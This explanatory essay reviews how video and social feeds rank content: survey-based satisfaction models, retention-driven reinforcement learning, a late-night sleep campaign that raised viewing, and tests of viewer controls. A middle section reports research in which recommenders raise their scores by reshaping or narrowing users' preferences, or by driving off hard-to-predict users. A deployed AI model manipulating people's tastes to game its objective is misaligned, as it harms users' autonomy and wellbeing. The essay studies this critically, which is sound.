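Bakhshi and colleagues change the score only when the survey model is fairly confident. If *p* is the predicted chance that someone would say they are likely to return for more, the rule is:

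- If *p* is above 0.76, add a fixed bonus.
- If *p* is below 0.38, subtract *β* × (0.38 − *p*), where *β* is a number the company sets.
- Otherwise, leave the score alone.

With these thresholds, about 80% of the boosted videos deserve the boost and about 60% of the demoted ones deserve the demotion, so the company is willing to make two mistaken demotions for every three correct ones. If A and B kept the same probabilities under this question, B would get no bonus and A would lose 0.08 × *β*.

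Meta also uses the predictions during retrieval, to build profiles of people's interests and find more candidates that suit them. It reports that Reels now shows more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones. This fits the earlier model of the clock enthusiasts, since a survey could reveal how much they enjoyed a clock video, provided that the service had shown them one.

### YouTube's valued watchtime

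YouTube described a similar approach in 2021. It asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts the time spent on a video as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives it four or five. If the woman had rated everything she watched, only the four-minute tap video would have counted as valued watchtime, not the hundred minutes she spent on the celebrity quarrel.

YouTube checks its predictions of everyone else's ratings against survey answers held out of the model's training data. A simple way to rank by valued watchtime would be to multiply each video's expected watch time by its chance of a high rating. Video A would get 40 × 0.3 = 12 valued seconds and video B would get 22 × 0.7 = 15.4, so B would again rank first.

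Ratings can also show how much to trust a person's other actions. YouTube gives the example of someone who shares every video they watch, including those they rate one or two stars. For that person, the system learns to give little weight to shares.

YouTube limits borderline videos even when viewers rate them highly. For example, some people say they are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat.

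### Training the main model on the answers

Kuaishou's method trains the ranking model itself on survey answers instead of adding a term to its score. The main difficulty is that billions of clicks and watch times can drown out a few answers. Li and colleagues deal with this in four steps:

1. A main network learns from viewing records which of two videos a person responded to more strongly.
2. A side network learns from the surveys to score videos that people called satisfying above those they called unsatisfying. It shares the main network's information about the viewer and the video, but has a small set of extra parameters of its own.
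3. The engineers block each kind of data from changing the other network's parameters in these first two tasks. The clicks therefore can't drown out the answers, and a few odd answers can't destabilise the main network.
4. A further training penalty pushes the main network to rank the satisfying video in each surveyed pair above the unsatisfying one.

The last step adapts direct preference optimisation, a method for training chatbots on people's choices between two replies. Let *m*⁺ and *m*⁻ be the main network's scores for the satisfying and the unsatisfying video, and *s*⁺ and *s*⁻ the side network's scores for the same two. The penalty is

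−ln σ(0.1 × [ln(*m*⁺/*s*⁺) − ln(*m*⁻/*s*⁻)])

where σ is the function that turned *z* into a probability above. The penalty shrinks as the main network favours the satisfying video by a wider margin than the side network does. When viewers open the app, only the main network ranks the videos.

Kuaishou tested this for seven days in two parts of its service, on 5.1% of traffic. "Satisfied" answers rose by 0.93% in one part and 0.53% in the other, and "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. Watch time rose by 0.56% and 0.46%.

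In a later Kuaishou paper, *Uncertainty as Remedy*, Shao, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to get closer to satisfaction without more survey answers. They start from videos on which the usual signals disagree, such as one that ranks near the top for predicted watch time but near the bottom for predicted likes. Ordinary training gives these videos the same weight as easy cases in which every signal agrees, so the easy cases dominate.

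Their model predicts both a score *μ* for each video and a variance *σ*², which is larger when the signals conflict. The predicted chance that video *i* belongs above video *j* is

Φ((*μ*ᵢ − *μ*ⱼ) / √(*σ*ᵢ² + *σ*ⱼ²))

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a value. If the scores differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the chance is 84%. If both variances are 2, it falls to 69%. Training then gives more weight to the pairs with the largest combined variance.

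This only makes sense if conflicting signals indicate that behaviour is a poor guide to satisfaction. To check, Shao and colleagues used questionnaire answers to measure how far the ranking implied by behaviour differed from the ranking implied by satisfaction. Across 3 million samples, this difference correlated with the model's uncertainty at 0.65, so a service can partly tell from its own log where the log is unreliable. On past data, the new model's ranking also fitted the questionnaire answers better than the previous model's did.

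### Inferring value from many actions

Researchers can also estimate how strongly a like or a reply indicates value without using surveys. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) treat value as a hidden variable that affects everything a person does with an item. They then estimate the probability that the person values the item, given all those actions. This requires an "anchor", an action whose meaning they think they know. They used Twitter's "See less often" button, assuming that nobody who clicks it values the tweet.

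The anchor helps because it identifies a group of tweets that people didn't value. If an action is rare in that group but common elsewhere, it is good evidence of value. In the simplest version, assuming that people value half of all tweets they are notified about,

P(not valued | action) = 0.5 × P(action | "See less often") / P(action)

Suppose people click on 10% of all notifications, but on only 7% of those they also mark "See less often". If half of all notifications have no value to the person receiving them, and people click on these at the same 7% rate, then the chance that a clicked notification has no value is 0.5 × 0.07 / 0.10 = 0.35, and the chance that the person values it is 0.65.

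This version failed on real data. People often click on a tweet to see what it is before they choose "See less often", so they may click on unwanted tweets more often than on others. If people had clicked on 30% of the unwanted tweets, the formula would give a 150% chance of no value. The researchers therefore built a model of which actions lead to others, including the link from clicking on a tweet to rejecting it, and fitted it to three days of notification data from millions of users.

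The full model estimated the probability of value at 0.65 after a click, 0.77 after watching a video and 0.93 after a reply. It also captured combinations that a weighted sum would miss. A long session was strong evidence of value (0.91) when someone had opened the app through a notification, but much weaker evidence (0.64) after a click inside the app, since the person was already using it.

Milli, Belli and Hardt judged the method by whether its estimates looked sensible, not by whether it raised engagement, because a good measure of value ought to differ from engagement. They suggested comparing the estimates with survey answers as a further test. The figure for replies shows why that test is needed. The paper mentions that people may reply because a tweet makes them angry, and Epstein and colleagues later found that replies on X matched people's values much less well than likes did. Someone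 who argues with a tweet she hates may never click "See less often". The anchor then misses her dislike, and the model counts her reply as strong evidence that she valued the tweet.

*MTRec* (2025) goes further and infers satisfaction from behaviour alone. It assumes that people act to maximise their satisfaction over time, and uses their actions to work out what they must have enjoyed. The two-selves model and the experiments on self-control give reasons to doubt that assumption. The paper reports a 7% rise in viewing time in a live test, but this doesn't show that the method correctly identifies what satisfies people.

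### What the gains prove

The live tests of these methods report different things:

| Source | Survey answers | Complaints | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's True Interest model | high ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | not given | total engagement +5.2% |
| Yu and colleagues (TikTok) | "inappropriate" answers −2.06% | reports −1.75%, dislikes −2.57% | not given |
| Bakhshi and colleagues (Meta) | not given | reported content −1.36%, "not interested" −2.6% | likes +0.17%, sessions per user +0.03% |
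| Li and colleagues (Kuaishou) | "satisfied" +0.93% and +0.53% | not given | watch time +0.56% and +0.46% |
| Shao and colleagues (Kuaishou) | not given | not given | watch time +0.22% over the previous system |

In the tests that measured both, satisfaction and engagement rose together. Meta's test involved more than 10 million users, so its result is unlikely to be due to chance. In a related case, YouTube's total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when it demoted sensational, tabloid-style videos. These results suggest that a company can please viewers without giving up engagement.

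They also make sense in the two-selves model, where a feed that holds people's interest for longer raises both the time they spend and what they gain from it. In the invented service, putting B first reduces expected watch time at that place in the feed by 18 seconds, but if she enjoys B she may watch more videos afterwards or come back sooner. An ordinary engagement ranking misses some of these opportunities because its predictions are imperfect, so better information can improve both measures.

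But the two may still conflict. Bakhshi and colleagues write that optimising for what users intend "can resolve longstanding trade-offs between growth and responsibility". Their evidence is a 14-day test in which sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large, and they acknowledge that the test can't establish effects on long-run value. A company that has already made the easy improvements may still have to choose between a ranking that people rate more highly and one that keeps them watching longer.

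Published results are also a selected sample, because companies mostly launch and write about changes that keep engagement up. Meta says that every deployed use of its survey model improved its top-level retention measures. Suppose a company tries ten weights on its survey term. All ten raise ratings, but the five highest reduce watch time, so the company launches one of the lower weights and publishes that result. Readers see satisfaction and engagement rise together, but don't learn that a higher weight would have satisfied viewers more.

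Some of the gain in engagement may be unrelated to satisfaction, because a survey model also adds new features and computing power to a ranking system, and either could improve its predictions. In the 2019 test described earlier, enlarging YouTube's network alone raised survey ratings. A company could separate the two explanations by comparing its survey model with an equally large extra model trained only on clicks and watch time.

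Shao and colleagues present their live results as improvements in "user satisfaction metrics", but these are watch time, likes, return visits and similar behaviour, with no survey answers. Their comparison with questionnaires used past data, so it can't show whether viewers rated the new feed more highly.

When companies report survey answers, these generally come from the same kind of question they trained the model on. A model trained to find videos that "match my interests" should raise the share of people who say that videos match their interests. The woman might well rate her feed higher on that question if it contained more celebrity quarrels. Whether the time was worth it is a separate question. Meta has tens of thousands of answers to that question, but its published test of the True Interest model doesn't report whether they improved. A stronger test would train the ranking on one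 question, judge it by another, and report the results for every weight the company tried.

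## Optimising for return visits, and how system and viewer change each other

A two-week test can show that viewers rate a new feed more highly, but it ends before most dissatisfied viewers would have left. Defenders of engagement ranking argue that the trade-off between engagement and satisfaction disappears over a longer period. If people eventually abandon services that disappoint them, a company that plans years ahead will want to satisfy its viewers. In the interview *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), the researcher Jonathan Stray said there was "a pretty good argument" that people who return to a product for months or years are getting something out of it. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models this argument formally. In its model, a person's rate of use rises while recommendations are good enough and otherwise falls until she leaves. Heavy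 use also reduces her interest, so even a company that cares only about long-run use has a reason not to exhaust that interest.

The argument assumes that people can tell when a service is bad for them, and that they can leave without losing much. The students who would have paid to take everyone off TikTok kept using it because they didn't want to be the only ones to leave, so their return visits didn't show that they were glad the app existed.

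### Clickbait loses users slowly

The best evidence for the argument comes from experiments on low-quality posts. Cunningham and colleagues describe one in which Facebook removed many of the quality terms from the ranking score for a random group of users. The experiment is known from leaked documents and later reporting. The most important of these terms were the penalties on clickbait and on "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active overall. A team that ran the usual one- or two-week test would have concluded that the penalties reduced engagement.

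When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time also took a while to rise. Three weeks into the test, it was down by 0.5%.

These are two cases, and the account of the Facebook experiment gives only the direction of the two-year result. But staff from seven platforms attended the workshop behind the paper, and participants generally believed that many kinds of quality measure increase long-term retention. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for four and a half years, said in the interview with Stray that it is hard to persuade anyone to accept worse figures now for a benefit two years away.

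Cunningham works out how much weight quality should get if a company cares only about retention. If engagement, quality and a post's effect on retention all follow bell curves and are measured in standard deviations, the best weights are:

weight on engagement = (*ρ*ₑ − *γρ*_q) / (1 − *γ*²)

weight on quality = (*ρ*_q − *γρ*ₑ) / (1 − *γ*²)

Here *ρ*ₑ and *ρ*_q are the correlations of engagement and quality with retention, and *γ* is the correlation between engagement and quality. Suppose *ρ*ₑ is 0.4 and *ρ*_q is 0.2. If *γ* is zero, quality should get half as much weight as engagement. If *γ* is −0.3, so that more engaging posts tend to be of lower quality, the weights become 0.51 for engagement and 0.35 for quality, or about 70% as much for quality. Quality needs more relative weight in this case because ranking by engagement brings in more low-quality posts.

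Companies don't know these correlations well, because they can't observe how much a single post contributed to someone's decision to stay. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms have no agreed method for finding the weights that maximise retention. Companies would need to run many large, long experiments, and ordinary records don't separate the effect of the posts from differences between the people who saw them.

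### Hostile posts can bring people back

Cunningham separates low-quality content, such as misleading headlines, from "sensitive" content, which includes nudity, abuse, hate speech and extreme partisanship. He reports that demoting sensitive content often lowers retention. This is probably because some viewers enjoy sensitive content, such as a nasty political argument, whereas clickbait disappoints the people who click on it.

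The effect is probably small. Cunningham says it is typically closer to 0.1% or less, and his summary table gives the overall correlation between sensitivity and retention as zero. He is sceptical of a much larger published estimate. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues estimated from a field experiment that hiding the most toxic 7% of content on Facebook cut the amount people consumed there by 20%. That would mean people gave up almost three posts for every one hidden, and Cunningham wasn't convinced that the researchers had ruled out differences in who dropped out of each group. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the ranking that moved toxic posts lower reduced time on Facebook slightly but increased it on X, so the effect may also depend on the service.

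Companies that want to retain users therefore have a commercial reason to demote clickbait, but little reason to demote hostility. They often demote hostile posts anyway, partly on principle and partly because such posts cause trouble with advertisers, app stores and regulators. In 2021 Facebook stopped using the likelihood of comments and shares as a reason to promote political posts. Two other platforms at the workshop said they also rank political and health content differently.

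Demoting sensitive content doesn't always follow users' wishes either. Cunningham writes that platforms have often been disappointed to find that users, when asked, are fairly positive about such content. Some people who return for heated arguments would still choose them on reflection.

### Learning from a reward that arrives days later

A small change in retention matters a great deal to a company. Suppose that after each visit a viewer comes back with probability *p*, and otherwise leaves for good. She makes 1/(1 − *p*) visits on average, counting the first. That is 10 visits if *p* is 0.90 and 11.1 if *p* is 0.91. One extra percentage point produces 11% more visits, whereas most ranking improvements raise watch time by a fraction of 1%.

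The difficulty is working out which recommendations deserve the credit. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for this kind of problem, in which a system makes many choices before it receives a reward. The system learns to predict the total future reward from a viewer's current situation, and then scores each option as:

value of showing a video = reward now + *d* × predicted future reward afterwards

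The discount *d* lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the system considers only the immediate reward, and close to 1, it gives next week's rewards nearly as much weight as today's. Suppose the reward is one point per return visit. If the system raises its prediction of the woman's future visits from 10 to 10.02 after she watches the tap video, it can credit the video with 0.02 points immediately instead of waiting until Thursday. It can make such predictions only because it has learned from many earlier viewers who did or didn't come back.

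Kuaishou has used reinforcement learning in its short-video feed. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system designed to maximise the long-run value of the relationship between a viewer and a video maker. Kuaishou ran it on 20% of its users in November and December 2024. Average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%.

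The paper says that even a 0.02% gain in retention means millions more active users at Kuaishou's scale. That seems too high, since 0.021% of a billion people is only 210,000. That is still many people, but most services could never detect so small an effect. If 90% of users return in a given week, a test using one week's data would need about 40 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

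Many companies instead look for short-term behaviour that predicts return. In the model described in *Save, Revisit, Retain*, for example, Pinterest looks at whether people go back to saved images within a day or a week. In a two-month test with about 12 million users per group, clicks on these revisited images rose by 0.95% to 1.42%, and the number of active users rose slightly.

The timing of a "like" can also help. *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation* (2026) treats a late "like" as a sign that someone still appreciated a video after watching much of it. Giving extra weight to late "likes" raised the service's seven-day retention measure by 0.12% in month-long tests. The gain could shrink if video makers learned to wait until the end to ask for "likes".

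Reinforcement learning doesn't always optimise beyond the current visit. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a test on 40 million users of a video service. The system planned ahead only within a session, and the number of videos watched rose by 8.85%. The paper presents this as greater satisfaction, but in the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a feed that is harder to stop watching would also lengthen sessions.

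### Inferring value from the timing of visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose using the timing of return visits to tell the two selves apart. They assume that a session which pleases the impulsive self raises the chance of a return only briefly, while a session the reflective self values raises it for longer.

They describe visits with a Hawkes process, a model originally popular for earthquakes, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another:

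rate of return = *μ* + Σ [*a*₁*b*₁ exp(−*b*₁*t*) + *a*₂*b*₂ exp(−*b*₂*t*)]

The sum runs over past sessions, *t* is the time since each one, and *μ* is a constant base rate. A session directly triggers *a*₁ extra visits on average through the impulsive self and *a*₂ through the reflective self. The impulsive effect fades at rate *b*₁, which is faster than the reflective effect's rate, *b*₂.

Suppose the woman spends one session on home repairs, with *a*₁ = 0.1 and *a*₂ = 0.4, and another on the celebrity quarrel, with *a*₁ = 0.4 and *a*₂ = 0.1. The table uses the paper's simulation settings, *b*₁ = 4 and *b*₂ = 1, with time in days.

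| Time since the session | Extra visits per day after repairs | Extra visits per day after the quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 1.70 |
| One day | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Two days | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Each session directly triggers half an extra visit on average, so a company that only counted return visits would rate them equally. It could distinguish them by timing, because the quarrel brings her back within hours, while the repairs still have an effect two days later.

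The method starts with a vector for each video and finds the two vectors for each viewer that best explain her pattern of visits: one for what she finds moreish and one for what she values. It then ranks videos by the second vector alone. Agarwal and colleagues prove that with enough data this recovers the right answer, as long as the two effects fade at different speeds and her sessions vary enough. The proof also requires that what the service shows her doesn't depend on when she visited before. Real services break this condition because every visit changes the next feed.

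So far the evidence comes from simulated viewers who behave exactly as the model assumes. Ranking by estimated value gave the viewer the highest value possible. Ranking by a mixture of value and moreishness gave her roughly half as much once the two selves' tastes were even slightly opposed. One test used about a million sessions from a single viewer. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take 280 years to produce that many, so a real service would have to pool the records of similar people, as the paper suggests.

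The method's weak point is its assumption that only valuable sessions have lasting effects. Habits last too, as Allcott and colleagues found when they paid people to cut down. If watching the quarrel builds a habit of opening the app, and the habit fades slowly, the method will count quarrels as something she values. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addiction. In their simulations, the errors in the estimated tastes were very large when both effects faded at the same speed.

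The method can also make the opposite mistake. The table assumed that the repair session would bring her back, but she may have no reason to return once the tap stops dripping. Agarwal and colleagues expect return visits to be a better guide than engagement on average, even if they mislead in some cases. This is plausible for news or entertainment, where people can come back for more of the same, but less so for advice that solves a problem.

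### A sleep reminder that kept people up

The artificial viewers have fixed tastes, which the service only has to discover. A real person's viewing changes the model, which changes what she sees, and that may change what she likes. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that a change in her viewing is hard to interpret. The service may have learned more about her, she may have changed, or the service may have taught her to behave in ways that suit its target.

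A public-spirited campaign on one of China's largest short-video services shows how unpredictable this loop can be. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, discussed earlier as evidence that exploring people's tastes can raise engagement, describes the campaign. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips of under 30 seconds telling viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time to sleep.

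From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the service added a bonus to the ranking scores of these clips for a random 10% of its users, but only between 1 and 5 a.m. The bonus didn't guarantee that a clip would appear, and it ended for each user once one did. A typical user received about 400 videos a day, so the campaign replaced at most one of them. The researchers compared 100,000 users each from the treatment and control groups. About 18.5% of the treatment group received at least one reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group.

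The campaign had the reverse of its intended effect:

| Measure | Campaign week | Following eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +3.6% to +6.9% |
| Total use of the app | +2.18% | about +0.8% to +1.0% for six weeks, then no clear effect |
| Time watching live broadcasts | no clear effect | no clear effect |

Most of the treatment group never saw a reminder, and these averages include them. For people who saw one because of the bonus, the researchers estimate that the short clip urging them to go to bed increased their late-night time on the app by 93% during the campaign.

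That is hard to believe, but the basic finding passes several checks. The two groups had used the app equally in the week before. Among people who never opened it between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign, and so couldn't have received the bonus, the two groups didn't differ. Time spent on live broadcasts, which the feed's ranking system doesn't control, didn't change. If the company had counted only how many people received a reminder, it would have thought the campaign was a success.

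### Why the effect lasted

The researchers call their explanation "forced exploration". It has three steps:

1. Before the campaign, the system underestimates how much some people like celebrity videos. It rarely shows them any, so it gets too little evidence to correct the mistake.
2. The bonus puts a celebrity clip in front of these people, and many respond well to it.
3. The system learns from their responses, and goes on recommending related videos after the bonus has ended.

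This resembles the case of the clock enthusiasts, except that the service ran this trial by accident, through a campaign meant to get people to go to bed.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games made up a 3.9% larger share of the treatment group's recommendations than of the control group's, and anime a 2.5% larger share, while the share of videos about books was 2.4% smaller. The categories that gained most tended to be those the system had already been recommending to celebrity fans. A mere novelty effect from the clips should have faded quickly and left the rest of the feed unchanged.

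Other evidence fits less well. Celebrity entertainment rose only from 2.03% of recommendations to about 2.04% in those eight weeks, which seems a small change to cause such a large effect. The researchers also expected the system to learn most about people who had been getting a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates followed that pattern, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant.

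People in the treatment group also became more likely to watch what the service showed them in almost every category, including those unrelated to celebrities. The researchers think the system had become better at choosing videos within each category. But the clips might also have acted as advertisements for the app, making people like everything on it more. The researchers can't rule this out, though they would then expect those people to have watched more live broadcasts too.

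Habit is another possible explanation, since someone who stays up late for a week may find it easier to do so the next week. The researchers reply that habit would repeat people's old viewing patterns, not change the mix of videos. This doesn't rule out habit, because people may want different things at 3 a.m. than at noon. If late-night feeds contain more games and fewer books, staying up later would change the mix even if the system learned nothing new about anyone.

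The experiment randomly assigned the bonus but not the learning, so it is strong evidence that the campaign raised use and weaker evidence about why. A third group could have separated the explanations if it had received the same clips while the service left its responses out of the training data.

The study also has no data on sleep, mood or satisfaction. Some people may have found videos they enjoyed, though it is doubtful that extra viewing between 1 and 5 a.m. benefited viewers. The researchers suggest that services could deliberately use such campaigns to discover hidden tastes.

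### Reasons to make viewers easier to predict

According to the researchers, the sleep campaign revealed tastes that people already had. More worryingly, a system could also improve its results by changing people's tastes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by making better predictions, or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. For example, it could narrow people's interests or drive away those whose interests are hard to guess.

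A system that learns only from the next click cannot learn that changing users is beneficial, because the benefit comes later. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive "hidden", and show that a change in training can reveal it. In their simplest example, a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating subtracts half a point now and adds a full point in the next round. A program that maximises only its score in the current round should never cooperate, and ordinary training produced programs that almost never did.

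The researchers then trained many copies at once, and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Cooperation often spread, because copies that happened to cooperate scored better later and so survived, even though each still learned from one round at a time.

They found a similar pattern in a simulated news service. Recommenders trained with this kind of selection predicted clicks more accurately, and their users' interests changed faster and further. In many runs, a single type of reader came to dominate the audience. The simulation assumed that showing someone an article always increased her interest in the topic, so it can't be used to estimate how much real readers' interests drift. But it does show that selection can increase drift without anyone intending it. Companies also select this way when they run several versions of a feed for months and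 keep the one with the best retention.

The same incentive can appear more directly in reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for what happens later. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because the service has more content for them, so a system that maximises long-term engagement gains by moving people towards the easier ones. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, credit this argument to several earlier papers, including one by Evans and Kasirzadeh.

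The simulated users begin with similar tastes and gradually adopt tastes they expect the feed to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also choose less randomly, which makes them easier to serve. The researchers scored each recommender by how well its choices matched users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed from random recommendations.

| Recommender | Match with current tastes | Match with starting tastes | Match with tastes under random recommendations |
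|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system got the most engagement, measured by how well recommendations matched users' current tastes, by leading users to a narrow range of preferences. Judged by their original tastes, what they ended up watching had slightly negative value. The short-term system also shifted tastes, but less. Adding the other two scores to the long-term system's goal largely prevented the shift. The paper describes the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell by 30%, to below the short-term system's level.

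Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which a long-term system would act on this incentive, and that not all real settings will be like it. They also don't treat every change of taste as harmful. Someone who comes to love opera after a few good recommendations hasn't necessarily been manipulated. One proposal is to ask people which changes in their tastes they would welcome. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) finds this promising, but warns that a company's interests may conflict with the answers.

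Evidence from real services supports parts of this argument. The experiment on X found that feeds can change people's political opinions, and the Kuaishou study shows that companies train recommenders for long-term rewards. But neither study shows a system selecting items because of their effect on people's tastes, and Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice.

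Outsiders can't easily measure whether a recommender changes viewers' tastes, because the systems are secret and few researchers can run their own experiments on video recommendations. *WATCHLENS* (Kim and Lee, 2026) offers free software for such experiments, but its own trial had 30 students and lasted four days, far too short to show a lasting change in taste. A large company could run a much better test by assigning people at random to a short-term or a long-term recommender for several months, then showing both groups the same varied set of videos and comparing what they choose. Kuaishou already had suitable groups in late 2024, but its paper reports only how much they watched and how often they came back, not whether their tastes had changed.

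## Viewer controls and legal limits on feeds

A viewer can try to correct recommendations that don't match her tastes. In Shirali's model of the woman who wants calm music, an extra click to show dislike makes a recommender much easier to retrain, but only if the service acts on the click. To check whether TikTok and YouTube do, researchers have used automated accounts, which can press the same button hundreds of times without varying their behavior.

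### Getting rid of a topic on TikTok

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran TikTok's app on simulated phones. A program first searched for a topic (cooking, fitness or sports betting) and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in the For You feed, TikTok's main feed, watching everything on the topic to the end and skipping the rest within two seconds. When the topic was cooking, 89 of the 200 videos were about it, compared with 17 for an account that skipped everything. For sports betting, the counts were 89 and 3.

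To compare ways of removing a topic from a feed, the researchers needed several accounts with the same viewing history. They recorded the data that the app sent to TikTok while one account watched videos, then sent matching data from new accounts. TikTok treated the new accounts as if they had watched the same videos, and their feeds contained about as much cooking as the original's.

In a first test, copies of a cooking account went through another 200 videos in one of three ways. Two accounts did each.

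| What the account did with cooking videos | Share of its feed about cooking |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Marked them "not interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure was not significantly different from the share in an unpersonalised feed. The researchers then ran a fuller experiment five times for each topic. In 10 of the 15 runs, marking videos "Not interested" reduced the amount of the topic in the feed significantly more than skipping them did, even though these accounts watched each video before marking it. The other five runs showed no clear difference.

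For the next 200 videos, some accounts stopped objecting and went back to watching the topic. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" if one of these accounts received significantly more of the topic than a matching account that kept objecting.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

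The experiment can't show whether a topic comes back by itself, because these accounts had also started watching videos about it to the end again. Someone who goes back to watching cooking videos probably wants more of them, and a responsive feed should supply them.

Sports betting is a harder case. Suppose a man who is trying to give up gambling marks forty betting videos "not interested", then watches three to the end on a bad night. TikTok can't tell from the log whether he has changed his mind or slipped. In the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues, his reflective self pressed the button and his impulsive self watched the videos. To help him, a service would give the button more weight than the viewing for a long time.

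The programs were also more persistent than most people would be. They objected to every video they recognised as on the topic, and never liked a video or followed anyone. Kaplan and colleagues don't expect real users to get the same results, partly because the button is hard to find. A viewer has to open the "share" menu or hold a finger on the video to reach it.

### Two very different results on YouTube

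Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, ran a similar test on YouTube in August 2022. Each automated account watched 40 videos on a topic such as right-wing politics or criticism of religion, then repeatedly tried one way of removing that topic from its recommendations. Clicking "not interested" on the home page worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted recommendations there on average. No method significantly reduced the unwanted recommendations beside a playing video, though watching the topic hadn't increased those much.

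Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* reported a much less encouraging result from real people. Its 22,722 volunteers used a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's recommendations. When a volunteer clicked it, the extension secretly pressed one of YouTube's own buttons, chosen at random for each person. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations and "not interested" only 11%, according to Popular Science's *Clicking 'dislike' on YouTube probably doesn't do much to customize your feed*. Removing a video from the viewing history prevented 29%, and "dislike" 12%.

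If a viewer would otherwise get 50 unwanted videos, using "not interested" would reduce that to 6 at the rate Liu and colleagues found, or to about 44 at the rate Mozilla found.

Several differences between the studies could explain this. Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube as usual and may have watched videos much like the ones they rejected, while Liu and colleagues' automated accounts did little except object and reload the page. Liu and colleagues counted videos from a fixed list of channels, whereas Mozilla looked for videos similar to any that a volunteer had rejected, whatever the subject. Mozilla's figure is therefore the better guide to how well the button works for an ordinary viewer. The other figure shows how well it can work for someone who uses it constantly and watches nothing like the videos they reject.

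Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, and 44% didn't know that the "not interested" button existed. Of those who did, 83% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, or about 46% of the whole sample. The survey doesn't show how many people keep using it. Those who knew about the buttons thought "don't recommend channel" worked better than "not interested", which fits Mozilla's results but not those from the automated accounts.

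### Feeds that wait for a tap

Other controls change how easily one video follows another, rather than which videos are chosen. Autoplay starts each video without a tap, and infinite scroll loads more as long as the viewer keeps swiping. Both remove moments when the viewer might decide to stop.

Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026), in *Am I in Control?*, tested removing these features with 20 people aged 21 to 28. The participants logged in to their own TikTok accounts on a tablet and tried four versions in varying order: the normal feed, one that paused after a fixed number of videos until they chose to load more, one where they had to start each video themselves, and one with both changes. A researcher interrupted each session after 4 to 12 minutes and asked how much control they had felt and how long they thought they had been watching.

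| Version | Sense of control | Average overestimate of time |
|---|---|---|
| Normal feed | 4.56 | 271 s |
| Tap to load more | 4.75 | 277 s |
| Tap to play | 5.25 | 200 s |
| Both | 5.20 | 187 s |

Having to start each video raised the sense of control by about 0.7 standard deviations, a large effect. Having to load more videos raised it by about 0.2, which could be chance in such a small sample. In every version, people overestimated how long they had been watching. The researchers suggest that a rapid run of unrelated videos feels mentally busy, unlike an absorbing task that makes time seem to pass quickly.

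A person who has pressed play on thirty videos will naturally report that she was in control, so the higher score may partly reflect the act of pressing the button. Because the researchers decided when each session ended, the study can't show whether anyone would have stopped sooner.

The participants preferred the version with occasional pauses, even though it helped less. They didn't much mind the pauses, but found it tiresome to start every video. One participant described opening TikTok to "let myself be carried along", and the researchers accept that people sometimes want this. Under the two-selves model, such viewing is a loss, but a tired person might deliberately choose an hour of it.

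### Why a default matters more than an option

Services often hide controls in menus, and people can't use controls they don't know about. Even a well-placed "not interested" button takes effort now for a better feed later, and viewers have to press it again for every unwanted video. People are also most absorbed when they most need to stop watching.

Low use of such controls doesn't prove that people don't want them. In the experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 89% of the people offered optional time limits used them. The researchers had shown participants the limits and explained how they worked, which few services do as prominently.

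A default also reaches people who never open a menu. Suppose, for illustration, that switching autoplay off saves a person 10 minutes a day. If autoplay is on by default and 5% of users switch it off, the average saving is half a minute. If it is off by default and 40% of users switch it back on, the average saving is 6 minutes. The 5% who would look for the option probably need it more than most, but the option would do better than the default only if a very large share of users switched autoplay back on.

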